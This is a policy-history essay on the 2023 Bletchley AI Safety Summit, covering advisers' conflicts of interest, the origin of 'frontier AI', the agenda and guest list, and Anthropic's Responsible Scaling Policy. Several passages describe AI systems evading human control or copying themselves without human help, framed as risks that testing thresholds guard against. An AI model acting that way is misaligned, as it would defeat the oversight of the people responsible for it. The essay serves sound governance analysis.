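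Clifford's published shareholdings include none of the three leading labs, but they include Faculty, since sold, and dozens of start-ups. Hogarth had also held shares in Faculty, and Clifford had invested in Phasecraft, a company that Hogarth chaired. A member of Clifford's family was a research scholar at the Centre for the Governance of AI and spent time on secondment at DSIT, which listed this in the register a year after the summit. This connection is arguably more relevant to the summit's focus than anything The Citizens found about Clifford, because the centre studies the risks the summit was about. The centre's history of British policy gives the Downing Street meeting only a small role.

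After the summit, Clifford told a House of Commons committee that he and his colleagues had taken "quite a broad view" of the agenda and had included sessions on bias, discrimination and interference in elections. If the dossier's explanation were right, one would expect these subjects to be absent. But their inclusion doesn't show how much of the agenda they took up, and Clifford had an obvious interest in making it sound broad.

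Christiano led OpenAI's work on making language models follow human intentions and left in 2021 to found the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. (He later joined the American safety institute.) The Citizens asked whether he still had a financial interest in OpenAI, and the government did not answer. The question was proper because he was advising on the oversight of his former employer, and the government could have settled it with a short reply.

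The dossier's other points about Christiano are weaker. In 2017 Open Philanthropy, the main funder in the effective altruism movement, gave OpenAI $30 million while Christiano worked at OpenAI, advised Open Philanthropy and shared a house with its executive director, Holden Karnofsky. The Citizens took these details from Open Philanthropy's own disclosure. They show a conflict of interest for Open Philanthropy to manage, over a private grant made six years before the summit. Christiano's position in 2023 deserved more attention than it got, because he sat on the board that advised the Taskforce while the Taskforce worked with his centre as a partner.

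Bengio, a Turing Award winner and one of the most cited scientists in AI, founded Mila, a research institute in Quebec. Google's donations to Mila might make the institute's head reluctant to offend Google, a kind of influence that the experts interviewed by Wei and colleagues called academic capture. But the dossier contains no sign that Bengio had softened his views to please Google, and people do not reliably agree with a lab because it funds their work. Lawrence, for example, held a Cambridge chair named after DeepMind and warned the Lords about regulatory capture. The ServiceNow connection has even less to do with the summit, because ServiceNow is not one of the leading labs and The Citizens did not explain what the company would gain from a discussion of catastrophic risk.

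Krueger, a Cambridge researcher, had a small role in the Taskforce. In September a minister told Parliament that Krueger would work with the Taskforce as it planned its research before the summit (Parallel Parliament, 2023). The minister also named Yarin Gal of Oxford as its first research director. The Citizens called Krueger "core" to the Taskforce and did not mention Gal.

The Citizens also listed five sums, totalling $2.34 million, that Krueger had received from effective altruist bodies. Open Philanthropy gave $1.25 million in two parts, the Survival and Flourishing Fund $880,000, the Long-Term Future Fund $200,000 and the EA Foundation Fund $10,000. Byline Times' *Inside the UK's Frontier Artificial Intelligence Taskforce*, which presents the same investigation to a wider audience, claims that Krueger had "personally received" about $2.3 million. The dossier does not contain the word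 "personally". Research grants normally pay for students, staff and computing, often through a university, but a reader of the article could easily think that Krueger was free to keep the money as personal income.

Even in the correct version, a researcher who depends on funders worried about catastrophe has a professional interest in governments sharing that worry. But that interest belongs to a research field and differs from the labs' interest. Safety researchers, for example, might welcome strict licensing that a lab would oppose. The dossier's two explanations, influence by effective altruists and influence by the labs, therefore partly compete. If effective altruists persuaded the government to concentrate on the frontier, the labs may not have needed to, and may not have been able to. The two groups did overlap, however, since Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI a grant.

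The timing is also a problem, because the government announced the advisory board a few days after it published the summit's objectives. Christiano and Bengio may have given advice earlier, but The Citizens offered no evidence that they did. The dossier was also selective, leaving out Stokes-Lampard and the board's two security officials. These were Anne Keast-Butler, who runs the intelligence agency GCHQ, and Matt Collins, the deputy national security adviser, and their presence suggests another source for the focus on cyberattacks and biological weapons. The most surprising omission is Hogarth's shares, since he was the only member of the Taskforce known to have owned part of a leading lab.

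The criticism would be stronger if it focused on how the government selected people rather than on their financial interests. The government chose several people who already took catastrophic risk seriously, put them together with security officials and asked them what was urgent. Their answer was predictable even if none of them stood to gain financially. Conflict-of-interest rules can't prevent this, because they don't cover views that people sincerely share.

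### The Lords report and the slow disclosure

At the September hearing, Baroness Stowell, the committee's chair, asked Hogarth how officials were managing his conflicts of interest. He answered that he and Sarah Munby, DSIT's most senior civil servant, had gone through every investment he had made. He mentioned the "definite lunacy" of taking an unpaid job and then giving up valuable shares for it, and said he welcomed scrutiny.

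Stowell wrote to Munby for details. Munby (2023) replied on 19 October that she and Hogarth had signed a joint statement on the measures, which was "commercially sensitive" and would stay private. She added that she was still "putting in place" measures for each holding, and offered a meeting. Two weeks before the summit, the public knew that Hogarth would give up some shares, but had no official list of them and did not know whether he had given them up yet.

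The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee heard 41 expert witnesses and concluded in *Large language models and generative AI* (2 February 2024) that the risk of regulatory capture was "real and growing". It thought capture could come about through lobbying, or through officials who know too little and depend on a narrow group of private experts. It also warned of groupthink, which it described as a dominant point of view that nobody systematically challenges. This description fits the Taskforce better than anything in the dossier.

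The committee was much gentler on Hogarth himself. Its members had discussed his case with him in public and with Munby in private, and were reassured. They wrote that there was "no suggestion of a link" between his investments, his appointment and the later changes in government policy. That conclusion did not come from an investigation, and the committee did not claim to have traced who made which decision. Still, its members had no motive to protect the government's AI policy. In the same report they complained that ministers had swung too far towards "a narrow focus on high-stakes AI safety" and called worries about existential risk exaggerated. Any signs that Hogarth's shares explained the swing would have strengthened their case, so they had reason to mention them.

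They objected that the government had told the public too little about what Hogarth had promised and had set no deadline for confirming that he had done it. They asked for more information about such arrangements in future, and for a public statement within six months of an appointment confirming that the measures were complete. They also wanted DSIT and the regulators to measure how new standards affect competition, train officials to rely less on industry and have outsiders criticise draft policies.

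The government's response, which Donelan (2024) sent to Stowell on 17 April, dealt with conflicts of interest in three sentences. Ministers agreed that integrity was important. Everyone who joined the research unit of the UK institute, the Taskforce's successor, had to declare any conflicts, and officials would manage these through a process Munby had agreed. Ministers did not promise a public statement within six months or at any other time. Elsewhere they mentioned partnerships with ethicists and plans to hire more experts on AI in society, so they did more to meet Harding's point than Stowell's.

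Stowell (2024) wrote back on 2 May that she was disappointed. She argued that protection against capture had to "go beyond declaring interests", and that even an unfounded impression of closeness between officials and technology leaders could do lasting damage to public trust. Two weeks later Donelan (2024) answered that the government had brought in outside expertise "without compromising our impartiality", and that the UK institute was not a regulator and would not decide regulation. The second point is a good answer to a charge of capture in the strict sense. But Donelan also expected the institute to supply "foundational insights" for regulation, which could give it a great deal of influence over the rules.

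DSIT (2024) added Hogarth's interests to its public registers on 18 October 2024, 16 months after he became chair. Under the Lords' proposal, confirmation would have come by mid-December 2023. The Lords made the proposal after that date, so the government did not break a rule in Hogarth's case. But it still let more than eight months pass after the Lords' report, and by then Sunak had lost an election and another party was in power.

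A freedom-of-information request may have finally led DSIT to publish Clifford's and Hogarth's declarations. On 12 September 2024 somebody asked for the declarations of two people with shares in Faculty, one of them Clifford. DSIT's *Response* (2024) shows that officials published Clifford's declaration on 10 October, the day they answered the request, and cited the public interest. They published Hogarth's eight days later.

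The new registers had gaps. Democracy for Sale's *Starmer's top AI advisor did not declare role at Hakluyt AI investment* reported that Clifford's register omitted his position with an investment fund run by Hakluyt, a consultancy. DSIT replied that he had declared all relevant interests to it in full. ARIA (2024), the government research agency he chaired, had listed the position in its own register that October, so he was not hiding it. The fault seems to lie with what DSIT chose to publish. Ian Blackford, a member of the Committee on Standards in Public Life, told Democracy for Sale that full transparency was "really critical" in such a case.

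The arrangement the government kept secret was fairly strict. If the government had published the frozen price and the list of sales in the summer of 2023, critics would have had much less to object to.

### Later jobs

The government could freeze the price of Hogarth's shares because shares have a price on a given day. It had no similar way to deal with jobs the Taskforce's people might take years later, and several of them went on to work for AI companies.

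Sunak left office in July 2024 and became a paid adviser to both Anthropic and Microsoft in 2025. The Advisory Committee on Business Appointments (ACOBA), which then reviewed former ministers' jobs, set the condition that he could not use privileged information from his time in government. It also barred him until July 2026, two years after he left office, from lobbying the British government for either company or advising them on contracts with it. These conditions restrict only what he does after leaving office. Donelan went to a consultancy, Fullbrook Strategies. ACOBA's *Advice Letter* (2025) to her describes the purpose of the committee's rules as protecting "the integrity of the government".

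Clifford's move to Anthropic caused more trouble, because he still had a public post. After the summit he wrote an AI growth plan for the government of Keir Starmer, Sunak's successor, and advised Starmer on AI. He also remained chair of ARIA, which spends public money on high-risk science. On 2 September 2026 Anthropic announced that he would lead its dealings with governments outside North America. He planned to keep the ARIA job, although ARIA was paying Anthropic for a commercial licence, as The Next Web's *Matt Clifford quits as ARIA chair over his Anthropic job* noted.

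Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, wrote to the AI minister two days later. In the committee's *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), she called the combination "a clear conflict of interest". She asked what assessment officials had made and how they would stop commercially valuable information from reaching Anthropic. She also asked whether any conflict would be too serious for the government to manage by having the person step out of the room. Clifford resigned from ARIA on 6 September, saying he did not want his new role to distract from the agency's work.

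McDonald (2026), the science minister, replied to Onwurah on 18 September that officials had learned of Clifford's plans on 31 July, assessed the conflict and agreed safeguards with him in August. He was to stay out of decisions that could benefit Anthropic. McDonald had agreed that Clifford would remain until 6 November while the search for a successor began. Under tighter rules for that period, ARIA would agree no partnerships with Anthropic and would report to the ministry every fortnight. The arrangement officials had approved in August lasted less than a week after it became public. As with Hogarth, they had relied on private safeguards and underestimated how bad the situation would look.

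Nobody has alleged that Clifford did anything improper, and The Next Web found no evidence that he did.

Less prominent people also moved, mostly from the labs into government as far as the public record shows. Jade Leung, an expert on the governance of frontier AI, joined the Taskforce from OpenAI in the autumn of 2023. By April 2024 the UK institute had 30 technical experts with a combined 168 years of experience in frontier AI, and Donelan told Stowell that its researchers and engineers had worked at leading AI companies. The government has published such totals several times, but it does not seem to have published how many of these people came from the three labs or how many have since joined them. Without those figures, it is impossible to tell whether Leung and Clifford are typical.

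The job that Clifford accepted in 2026 could have influenced decisions in 2023 only if he already hoped for work of that kind. The serious worry about revolving doors is that officials go easy on an industry because they hope to work in it. To show that this happened with Bletchley, a critic would need some sign from 2023 that Clifford or Sunak hoped for a job in the industry, such as early talks with a lab or a decision that is hard to explain otherwise. No such sign has come to light. The Citizens had tied Clifford to DeepMind, but he ended up at one of its main competitors.

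A later job is better evidence of sympathy. Companies tend to hire people who already share much of their outlook, and Anthropic is unlikely to have chosen a man who dismissed its warnings. The appointments therefore make it somewhat more likely that Sunak and Clifford were already comfortable with the labs' view of AI in 2023. But that was already clear at the time from Sunak's speeches and the summit itself, and the jobs don't show whether the labs had persuaded the two men or they had reached the view on their own.

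The later jobs matter more for future policy than for the summit itself. Tom Brake of the campaign group Unlock Democracy told the Guardian that people who take detailed knowledge of AI policy to a company can weaken the state's position when it later argues for caution. Clifford knows how British officials planned the summit, built the UK institute and negotiated with the labs, and he now speaks to governments on behalf of one of those labs.

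## The summit's agenda and guest list

The scope of the summit Hogarth and Clifford were preparing depended on the word "frontier". Three of the five objectives the government published on 4 September 2023 contained the phrase "frontier AI". After the government published the programme six weeks later, Jack Stilgoe, who studies the governance of technology at University College London, complained that ministers had let the AI industry set the agenda. He pointed to the word "frontier", which he said OpenAI had coined.

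### Where "frontier AI" came from

OpenAI did not coin the term "frontier AI". Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher on AI risk, asked Stilgoe for a source, and their exchange prompted Making Science Public's *Frontier AI* (2023), a search through newspapers and journals for earlier uses. In March 2018 China Daily reported that China's science minister, Wan Gang, wanted experts to tackle "frontier AI-related science issues". A month later CIO Magazine used "frontier AI research" for deep learning, the method behind most modern AI. The earliest academic articles the search found were published in 2019 by Chinese researchers writing about medicine and finance. In all these cases "frontier" meant little more than "advanced".

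The link between "frontier" and danger is newer, and the labs helped make it. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart et al., 2023) came out on 6 July 2023, a month after Sunak announced the summit. It defined frontier models as highly capable foundation models that could severely threaten public safety. Its examples were models that might help an amateur make a biological weapon, carry out devastating cyberattacks, produce tailored disinformation or evade human control. Ó hÉigeartaigh knew of no earlier proper definition. The law firm Bristows wrote that much of the summit's focus drew on this paper.

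"Frontier AI Regulation" had 24 authors. Four listed OpenAI as an affiliation, two listed Google DeepMind and one listed Microsoft. Another worked on the paper as a contractor for OpenAI. None came from Anthropic, though the authors thanked Jack Clark, one of its founders, for feedback. Most of the others worked at universities and think tanks, and four belonged to the Centre for the Governance of AI. Lab employees were a minority of the authors but made up half of the six lead authors, and OpenAI published the paper on its own website. The authors noted that their employers did not necessarily share their views.

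Two of the 24 authors went to work with the Frontier AI Taskforce within months. Jade Leung, a lead author, moved there from OpenAI. Divya Siddarth came on secondment from the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, according to the Taskforce.

The paper would be an unusual piece of lobbying. Anderljung and colleagues wrote that self-regulation was unlikely to be enough. They wanted developers to register and report to the state, and discussed regulators who could punish companies or require a licence before a company released a frontier model, or even before it built one. They also warned that regulators who know less than the industry are at risk of capture. Their remedies included bringing many interest groups into rulemaking and making officials wait before taking jobs with firms they had regulated. This would not reassure a follower of Stigler, who would expect established firms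 to like licences. Anderljung and colleagues saw that problem too, and suggested subsidies to help smaller developers comply.

On 26 July, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum. Confino (2023), in *Microsoft, Google, and OpenAI just became charter members*, called it possibly "the first true A.I. lobby". The companies promised to share safety research, agree on good practice and work with policymakers. Only organisations that developed and deployed frontier models could join. In their joint announcement, Google's *Frontier Model Forum*, the companies offered to support work on AI at the G7, at the OECD (a club of mostly rich countries) and between the United States and the European Union. They did not mention the British summit, which Sunak had announced seven weeks earlier. This omission suggests that they may not yet have planned to use the summit for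 their own ends, since the announcement was an easy chance to offer their help.

The government renamed its Foundation Model Taskforce the Frontier AI Taskforce on 7 September. The stated reason was that more capable systems might increase the dangers of cyberattacks and biological weapons. According to UK Parliament's *UK Artificial Intelligence Policy Update* (2023), ministers said the new name acknowledged the team's role in "evaluating risk at the frontier of AI". UKTN (2023), a British technology news site, quoted the official definition that came with the name. Making Science Public noticed that this definition is almost word for word the one in a July blog post from the Centre for the Governance of AI. Three of the paper's authors wrote that post, all of whom worked at the centre, not at a lab.

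By the time of the summit, the UK government had changed its definition. *Frontier AI*, its discussion paper for the guests, describes general-purpose models that can do many things and "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". The examples are the models behind ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Bard. The new wording is much closer to the Frontier Model Forum's, which covered models that do a wide variety of tasks and "exceed the capabilities currently present in the most advanced existing models". Officials probably consulted the companies' text when drafting their own, and the government acknowledged building on definitions from "various civil society and corporate actors".

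The two definitions differ by the words "match or". Read literally, the Forum's definition covers only models better than any that exist, while the government's also covers products already on sale. The companies can't have meant theirs literally, since nobody would then have qualified to join the Forum. Officials may therefore have been correcting careless drafting rather than standing up to the companies.

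The bigger change was that a model no longer had to be dangerous to count as frontier AI. In July, Anderljung and colleagues thought the models then in use did not yet appear dangerous enough to qualify. The summit's definition required only that a model be capable enough, so ordinary harms from ChatGPT, such as bias, could be discussed under the heading of frontier AI.

The labs contributed to the vocabulary, along with think tanks and academics who had worried about the same risks for years. The government took its first definition from a think tank, then switched to one that resembled the companies' own. It borrowed less of the policy. The July paper argued that the risks called for compulsory rules, but the British government had no plans for any. That choice would have suited a lab that wanted attention for its warnings and no new legal duties. But ministers had just published a light-touch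 white paper and had their own reasons to make it.

### Objections to the word

Some critics object to the word "frontier" regardless of who chose it. Helfrich (2024), in *The harms of terminology*, called for rejecting the term altogether. Schneier on Security's *How the “Frontier” Became the Slogan of Uncontrolled AI* (2024) compares today's "frontiersmen" to miners in the California gold rush of the 1840s, who trespassed on public land and still got to stake private claims to the minerals, and even to the water. It argues that today's frontiersmen likewise treat expansion as permission to break rules and get rich at other people's expense, hoping that the law can't keep up. Internet companies had done the same since the dot-com boom, while American regulators mostly ignored it.

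The comparison with gold miners is a good reason to distrust the "frontier" metaphor, but it fits the British use of the word badly. The miners wanted the state to stay away, whereas the Taskforce put "frontier" in its name to announce that the state would be inspecting. Making Science Public compared the word to the drawing that looks like either a duck or a rabbit, because some readers see innovation in it and others see a warning. That ambiguity probably made the word convenient for a government that wanted both to attract AI companies and to examine them.

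### What the scope left out

In an introduction for guests and the public, the UK government said the summit would focus on the risks of misuse, such as using AI to plan a biological attack or a cyberattack, and of losing control over advanced systems that no longer follow human intentions. It included "narrow" systems, which do a single task, only where they could be similarly dangerous. A program that designs toxic molecules might qualify, but software that sorts job applications, recognises faces or decides who gets a benefit would not.

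Misinformation, bias, discrimination and mass automation were also outside the main focus. The government said it did not want to minimise them, but that existing international processes and each country's own policies could best deal with them. It named the OECD, the Council of Europe, the Global Partnership on AI and the G7's Hiroshima process. It also pointed to its domestic work following its white paper.

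This division of labour is sensible, and the other bodies did exist. The first three were on the guest list. But the argument has two weaknesses. Frontier AI already had other forums too, since the Forum's founders had offered to support the Hiroshima process and the OECD's work. And the domestic process to which ministers referred everything else was on hold until after the summit. Ministers had received more than 400 responses to the white paper, and in September they told UK Parliament that they would reply only later in the year, so that they could take account of the summit. They had therefore delayed the policy that was supposed to deal with problems such as biased hiring software for a summit focused on frontier AI.

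### The programme

The UK government released the programme on 16 October. On the first day, after an opening session, guests would split up into eight roundtables.

| Roundtable | Subjects in the published programme |
|---|---|
| Misuse | Biological security and cybersecurity |
| Unpredictable advances | Sudden leaps in ability as models grow; forecasting; open-source models |
| Loss of control | Whether humans could lose oversight of very advanced AI, and how to prevent it |
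| Integration into society | Elections, bias, crime, online safety, global inequality |
| What developers should do | Risk thresholds, advance commitments, accountability |
| What national policymakers should do | Monitoring, licensing, open-source models |
| What the international community should do | Where countries most need to work together |
| What scientists should do | Technical solutions and urgent research |

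UKTN's *AI Safety Summit's day one agenda revealed* (2023) also listed the erosion of social trust among the topics. The first day would end with a panel on AI in education. On the second day, Sunak would meet a small group of governments, companies and experts, while Donelan and her foreign counterparts would agree on next steps.

Clifford's later claim that he and his colleagues took a broad view of the agenda is accurate but generous. Elections, bias and inequality shared one of the eight roundtables, and officials had limited it to the effects of frontier AI. Its scope therefore covered racial bias in a chatbot but, strictly speaking, excluded a wrongful arrest caused by an old facial recognition system.

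Other parts of the programme fit less well with the accusation that the labs shaped the summit's focus. Guests were to discuss licensing, accountability and what companies should promise before building bigger models. The government had also asked the companies to publish their safety policies for the summit. A host trying to protect the labs from scrutiny could have chosen easier subjects, although a lab hoping to shape future rules had good reason to want these discussed while it was present.

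In late September, Stacey and Milmo (2023) reported in the Guardian article *No 10 To Warn About Risks Of Using AI In Bioweapon Creation* that concern about the next generation of AI was growing in Downing Street. They said the danger that criminals or terrorists could use it to cause mass destruction would dominate the summit, and that British officials were touring the world to win support for a joint statement. In October, Fortune (2023) carried a Bloomberg report on a draft of that statement, in which Britain asked countries to recognise AI's potential for "catastrophic harm", with particular concern for cybersecurity and biotechnology.

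The security officials on the Taskforce's advisory board would probably have picked the same subjects, which are also high on the list in the July paper. This makes it very hard to separate the labs' influence from that of the security services. Loss of control is a better test, because it had long worried AI researchers and some of the labs' founders much more than it worried the security services. It got its own roundtable, which suggests that the AI safety community had a real effect on the programme. It is unclear whether the labs or the independent researchers in that community were responsible.

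### The guest list

Clifford said in early October that there would be about 100 guests, split roughly between ministers, company bosses, academics and civil society. UKTN's *AI Safety Summit will be limited to 'about 100 attendees'* (2023) reported that he chose this number because Bletchley Park is small and he wanted a focused discussion. The list the UK government published on the eve of the summit contains 120 organisations and governments, not counting Britain's own.

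| Type | Entries | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Governments | 27 | United States, China, Kenya, Ukraine |
| Companies and other industry bodies | 40 | OpenAI, Meta, Tencent, techUK |
| Universities and their institutes | 17 | Oxford, Stanford, National University of Singapore |
| Other research and civil society bodies | 29 | Ada Lovelace Institute, RAND, Royal Society |
| International organisations | 7 | United Nations, OECD, European Commission |
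| Trade unions | 0 | None |

The government grouped universities with civil society, which makes civil society's presence look larger than it was. The 29 non-university bodies in that group were a mix that included ARIA, the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Cohere for AI, a company's research arm. At least six concentrate on extreme risks from AI, including the Center for AI Safety and the Future of Life Institute. Open Philanthropy also attended. At least four are better known for their work on harms from existing systems, including the AI Now Institute and the Algorithmic Justice League. The selection favoured people who already accepted the summit's priorities, but it also included critics of those priorities.

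Industry had 40 of the 120 entries. UKTN's *US firms dominate AI Safety Summit attendees* (2023) pointed out that half of these organisations had their headquarters in the United States. The three leading labs, Google, Microsoft and the Frontier Model Forum had six entries between them. Entries are a poor measure of who did the talking, because OpenAI and Liverpool John Moores University have one each, although few people came to Bletchley to hear from the university.

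Nine of the 22 institutions listed as affiliations in the July paper were on the guest list, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, the Centre for the Governance of AI, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience and the Collective Intelligence Project. The people who had defined the subject came largely from the same circle as the people who would discuss it, which fits the Lords committee's later complaint of groupthink. The overlap is weaker evidence of control by the labs, since most of the nine are not labs, and any host who wanted expert guests on frontier AI in 2023 would have invited many of the same institutions.

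The absence of trade unions is harder to excuse. The government wrote in its introduction that AI would change "the way we live, work, and relate to one another". It invited Sony and Helsing, a German defence company, but no organisation that represents workers.

### The open letter and the rival events

On 30 October, two days before the summit, critics sent Sunak the open letter that Computer Weekly reported. The Trades Union Congress (TUC) organised it with Open Rights Group and Connected by Data, which campaigns for communities to have a say over data and AI. The organisers described the signatories both as more than 100 "organisations, experts and campaigners" and as more than 100 organisations, so the number of organisations may have been somewhat lower. The signatories included the main union federations of Britain, the United States and Europe, as well as Amnesty International, Liberty,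 Privacy International and Mozilla. Some people associated with the government's former AI Council also signed.

The signatories told Sunak that he had marginalised the "communities and workers most affected by AI". They called the summit a closed-door event that was "overly focused on speculation" about remote risks from systems built by "the very same corporations who now seek to shape the rules". They wanted him to deal with algorithms that fire people, unfair profiling of loan applicants, biometric surveillance, predictive policing and the growing power of a few technology companies. They asked for a wide range of experts and affected communities to have an "equal seat at the table", at Bletchley and in the work that followed, but did not ask him to cancel the summit or drop its subject.

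The guest list supports most of this complaint. AI Now and Mozilla both signed the letter and had places at the summit, which is consistent with the signatories' description of civil society's involvement as "selective and limited". The letter's claim about the labs is weaker than those of some of its organisers. The signatories wrote that the companies were seeking to shape the rules, while Abby Burke said in the press release that they were already setting the agenda. Neither document contains evidence of how the companies might have done this.

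The Citizens held a People's Summit for AI Safety in London on the same day. According to The Citizens' *AI Summit Press Release* (2023), experts, campaigners and creators met there to draw attention to the harm AI was already causing, and criticised the leading role of "Big Tech platforms" at Bletchley. The Citizens' advertisement for the event, *The People's AI Summit*, accused Sunak of letting "Twitter, Meta, and tech platforms" control him and set the AI agenda. Meta is a strange company to accuse of setting the agenda, since Meta's Nick Clegg complained about the focus on safety. The Citizens seem to have treated large technology companies as if they all wanted the same thing, so it is impossible to tell from their criticism which companies got what they wanted.

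Other events were more open to civil society. The AI Fringe, a series of talks from 30 October to 3 November, aimed to "complement" the summit and give historically underrepresented communities a platform, according to AI Fringe (2023). The AI and Society Forum, held alongside it on 31 October, covered the climate, education, policing, borders, workers' rights and creativity. The organisers of the open letter all spoke there, according to Cantwell-Corn, in *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a “missed opportunity”*. At one workshop, participants wrote their own agenda for Bletchley. Freeguard (2023), in *What would an alternative AI Summit look like?*, assumed that a summit is only one part of a longer process and that much of the important work of reaching agreement happens beforehand. If so, influencing the preparations over the summer mattered more than attending the summit, and civil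 society had too little opportunity to do either.

Some of the critics who were admitted issued their own statement on the first day, which appears in the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Post-Summit civil society communique* (2023) and AI Now Institute's *As leaders look to international dialogues, civil society summit attendees urge prioritizing*. Seven organisations and five individual experts signed it. They wanted governments to enforce existing laws, require independent tests at every stage of an AI system's life, make companies liable for harm and give regulators the power to punish. They also insisted that research meant to inform policy be independent of industry, and that companies not "assign and mark their own homework", nearly the same phrase Hogarth had used to justify the Taskforce. The signatories added that treating a narrow part of the industry as the main experts on AI could concentrate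 power further.

One of the seven was the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank that works on extreme risks. Jess Whittlestone, who worked there, was a lead author of the July paper. The centre evidently saw no contradiction between worrying about frontier AI and wanting action on present harms. The July paper had also said that governments should urgently address the risks of existing systems and that rules for frontier models should complement that work. Ministers kept the two subjects apart at Bletchley, though the experts who supplied the word "frontier" had not asked them to choose one over the other.

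Critics also spoke on the second day, when the group was smaller. Kak (2023), in *Remarks from AI Now ED Amba Kak on Day 2*, told government leaders and AI executives that they risked entrenching "the dominance of a handful of private actors" over the economy and social institutions. She blamed a surveillance-based business model, which had given a few companies the data, computing power, talent and money that AI requires. If the labs had fully controlled the summit, they probably would not have given her that audience. The Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings companies and campaigners together, was more positive about the civil society guests and the government's work, though its representative also thought about who was missing.

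### The rival firms' version

Supporters of open models worried about competition. The Lords committee that questioned Hogarth also heard from Andreessen Horowitz, which said large AI companies should not be able to form a government-protected "cartel" based on speculative claims about risk. Three days before the summit, Yann LeCun of Meta accused Altman, Hassabis and Amodei by name of "massive corporate lobbying" and attempted regulatory capture. He warned on X that if campaigns based on fear succeeded, a small number of companies would control AI.

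Hassabis told CNBC that he disagreed with most of LeCun's comments. He said the risks of AI included misinformation and bias today, misuse by bad actors, and, in the longer term, the difficulty of controlling very capable systems. He thought governments should prepare early rather than wait until something dangerous was imminent.

Meta and Andreessen Horowitz both had money at stake. Rules against releasing powerful models openly would have hurt Meta badly, and Andreessen Horowitz invested in start-ups that would have had to pay for any licence. Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic kept their best models closed, so the same rules would have cost them much less and weakened their free competitors. These interests alone are not enough to judge who was right. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had been concerned about the dangers of advanced AI long before he had a commercial chatbot, and Meta's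 Yann LeCun had argued for open research for years.

The programme gives LeCun's worry some support. Officials listed open-source models under unpredictable advances, and again among the things national policymakers might need rules for. Licences like those the July paper discussed would also be hardest on developers who release models openly, because nobody can recall a model once thousands of people have downloaded it. But the government also invited Meta, Hugging Face, Mistral, Stability AI and EleutherAI, all of which released open models, so the closed labs did not argue the point unopposed. If the closed labs wanted Bletchley to produce a licensing requirement that would keep rivals out, they failed. LeCun and Andreessen Horowitz were warning about a possible future law, and they had no better evidence than The Citizens had about who chose the summit's subject.

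### The case for a small and narrow meeting

Defenders of the summit argue that frontier AI deserved a meeting to itself. The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, thought governments should not neglect older kinds of AI but found Britain's choice understandable. It pointed out that frontier models can behave in ways nobody expects and were improving very quickly. Mustafa Suleyman, then head of Inflection AI, had said in September 2023 that his company would train models 100 times larger than the best of the day within 18 months. The UK government's official summary of the misuse roundtable (2023) is more restrained than critics of "doomsday" talk might expect. It records the view that GPT-4 and similar systems made attacks "slightly easier" for unsophisticated people, and that the danger would grow as models improved.

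The government could have invited the TUC in place of one of 40 industry bodies without making the summit any larger. Ministers are more likely to say something useful in a room of 20 people than in a hall of 2,000, which is a reason to keep the summit small but does not justify the choice of guests.

Sunak's most controversial invitation went to China. When some members of his party objected, he replied that there could be "no serious strategy for AI" without trying to engage all the leading AI powers, The San Juan Daily Star reported. China sent Wu Zhaohui, its vice-minister of science and technology, who told the summit that Beijing was willing to "enhance dialogue and communication" on AI safety. Alibaba, Tencent and the Chinese Academy of Sciences were also on the guest list. Ciaran Martin, writing for the Blavatnik School of Government, agreed with Sunak. He called concerns about Chinese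 surveillance entirely legitimate, but thought that no rules would be truly global without China's signature and that excluding China would not slow its AI development.

China's presence suggests a reason for the narrow scope unrelated to the labs. The open letter's signatories wanted Sunak to tackle biometric surveillance and predictive policing. Chinese officials would have found it very difficult to sign a joint statement on those subjects that Western governments could also accept. Every government there could agree that terrorists should not get help with biological weapons. No public document shows that British officials reasoned this way, but frontier risk was about the most promising subject for a prime minister who wanted the United States and China to sign the same statement.

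The Institute for Government, a British think tank, called the summit "a gamble" before it took place, and The Week's *Will Rishi Sunak's AI summit be a success?* reported that the organisers hoped it would produce a safety institute, an international panel to study AI's risks and a host for the next summit. Both the labs and Sunak could accept all three. Sunak badly wanted Britain to lead on something, and he could see without a lab's advice that a summit covering all of AI's problems would probably have ended without an agreement.

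## The safety policies the companies wrote

In September 2023 Michelle Donelan asked the leading AI companies to publish their safety policies in time for the summit. Each policy sets out how a company will test its models for dangerous abilities and what it will do if it finds them. The request let the labs describe responsible behaviour in their own words, and lawmakers in Europe and California later built on those descriptions.

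### One threshold, step by step

Anthropic (2023) put the first of these policies, its Responsible Scaling Policy, into effect on 19 September, six weeks before the summit. The policy covers only catastrophes that a model directly causes and that would not have happened without it. Anthropic defined a catastrophe as devastation on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It dealt with bias, misinformation and privacy elsewhere, so the policy's scope is nearly the same as that of the summit's agenda.

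Anthropic sorted models into AI Safety Levels, loosely modelled on the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous germs. It put Claude 2, its best model at the time, at level 2. A level 2 model might give a would-be terrorist information about biological weapons that a search engine would not, but too unreliably to be much use. Level 3 was the next threshold, and Anthropic planned to develop tests for biological weapons first.

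A model reaches level 3 if access to it would substantially raise the risk of a deliberate catastrophe, compared with access to search engines and textbooks. It also reaches level 3 if it shows early signs that it could copy itself and keep running without human help. Anthropic counted every ability that someone could bring out for less than 1% of the model's training cost, because someone who stole the model could cheaply remove the training that makes it refuse dangerous requests.

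Anthropic promised to run its tests whenever a model's "effective compute" had grown fourfold, and at least every three months. Effective compute combines the computing power used in training with improvements in method. The company wanted the tests to give a warning at about a sixth of the effective compute at which a model would become dangerous. For example, if a model would become dangerous at 600 units, the tests should give a warning at 100. In the worst case, Anthropic would test the model at 99 units, get no warning and carry on training. The next test would come at 396 units, still well short of 600.

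If a model reaches the warning threshold, Anthropic has to stop training until its security is good enough that terrorists and criminal hackers are unlikely to steal the model, and even a state could do so only at significant expense. Before releasing a level 3 model, Anthropic also has to let world-class experts attack the safeguards, probably for dozens of hours on each subject. If the experts get serious help with a catastrophic attack, Anthropic can't release the model. The company committed to pause whenever its ability to build models exceeded its ability to make them safe.

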